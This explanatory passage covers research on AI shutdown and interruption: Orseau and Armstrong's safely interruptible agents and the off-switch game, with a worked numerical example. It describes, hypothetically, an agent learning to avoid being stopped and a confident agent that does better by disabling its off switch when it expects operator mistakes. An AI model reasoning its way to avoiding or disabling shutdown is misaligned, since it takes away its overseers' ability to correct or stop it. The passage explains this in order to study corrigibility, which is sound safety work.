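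Two later results show that the conflict depends on how an agent learns and how certain it is. If the operator often stops the robot in the east corridor, the robot might learn to avoid it. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that, under suitable conditions, some learning methods don't acquire this kind of bias. One is Q-learning, which updates its estimates using the best action available next, whether or not the agent gets to take it. The result doesn't cover an agent that already understands what the button does and plans around it.

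*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes an agent that has a reason to let people switch it off. The agent is uncertain what people want, so it treats their decision to switch it off as information. Suppose the agent thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 units to the operator and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Going ahead is worth −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Letting an operator who knows the plan's value decide is worth 6 on average, because the operator stops the plan only if it is bad. If the agent is certain that the plan is worth 10, it gains nothing by letting the operator decide. If it also expects the operator to stop a good plan one time in ten, letting the operator decide is worth only 9, and the agent does better by disabling the switch.
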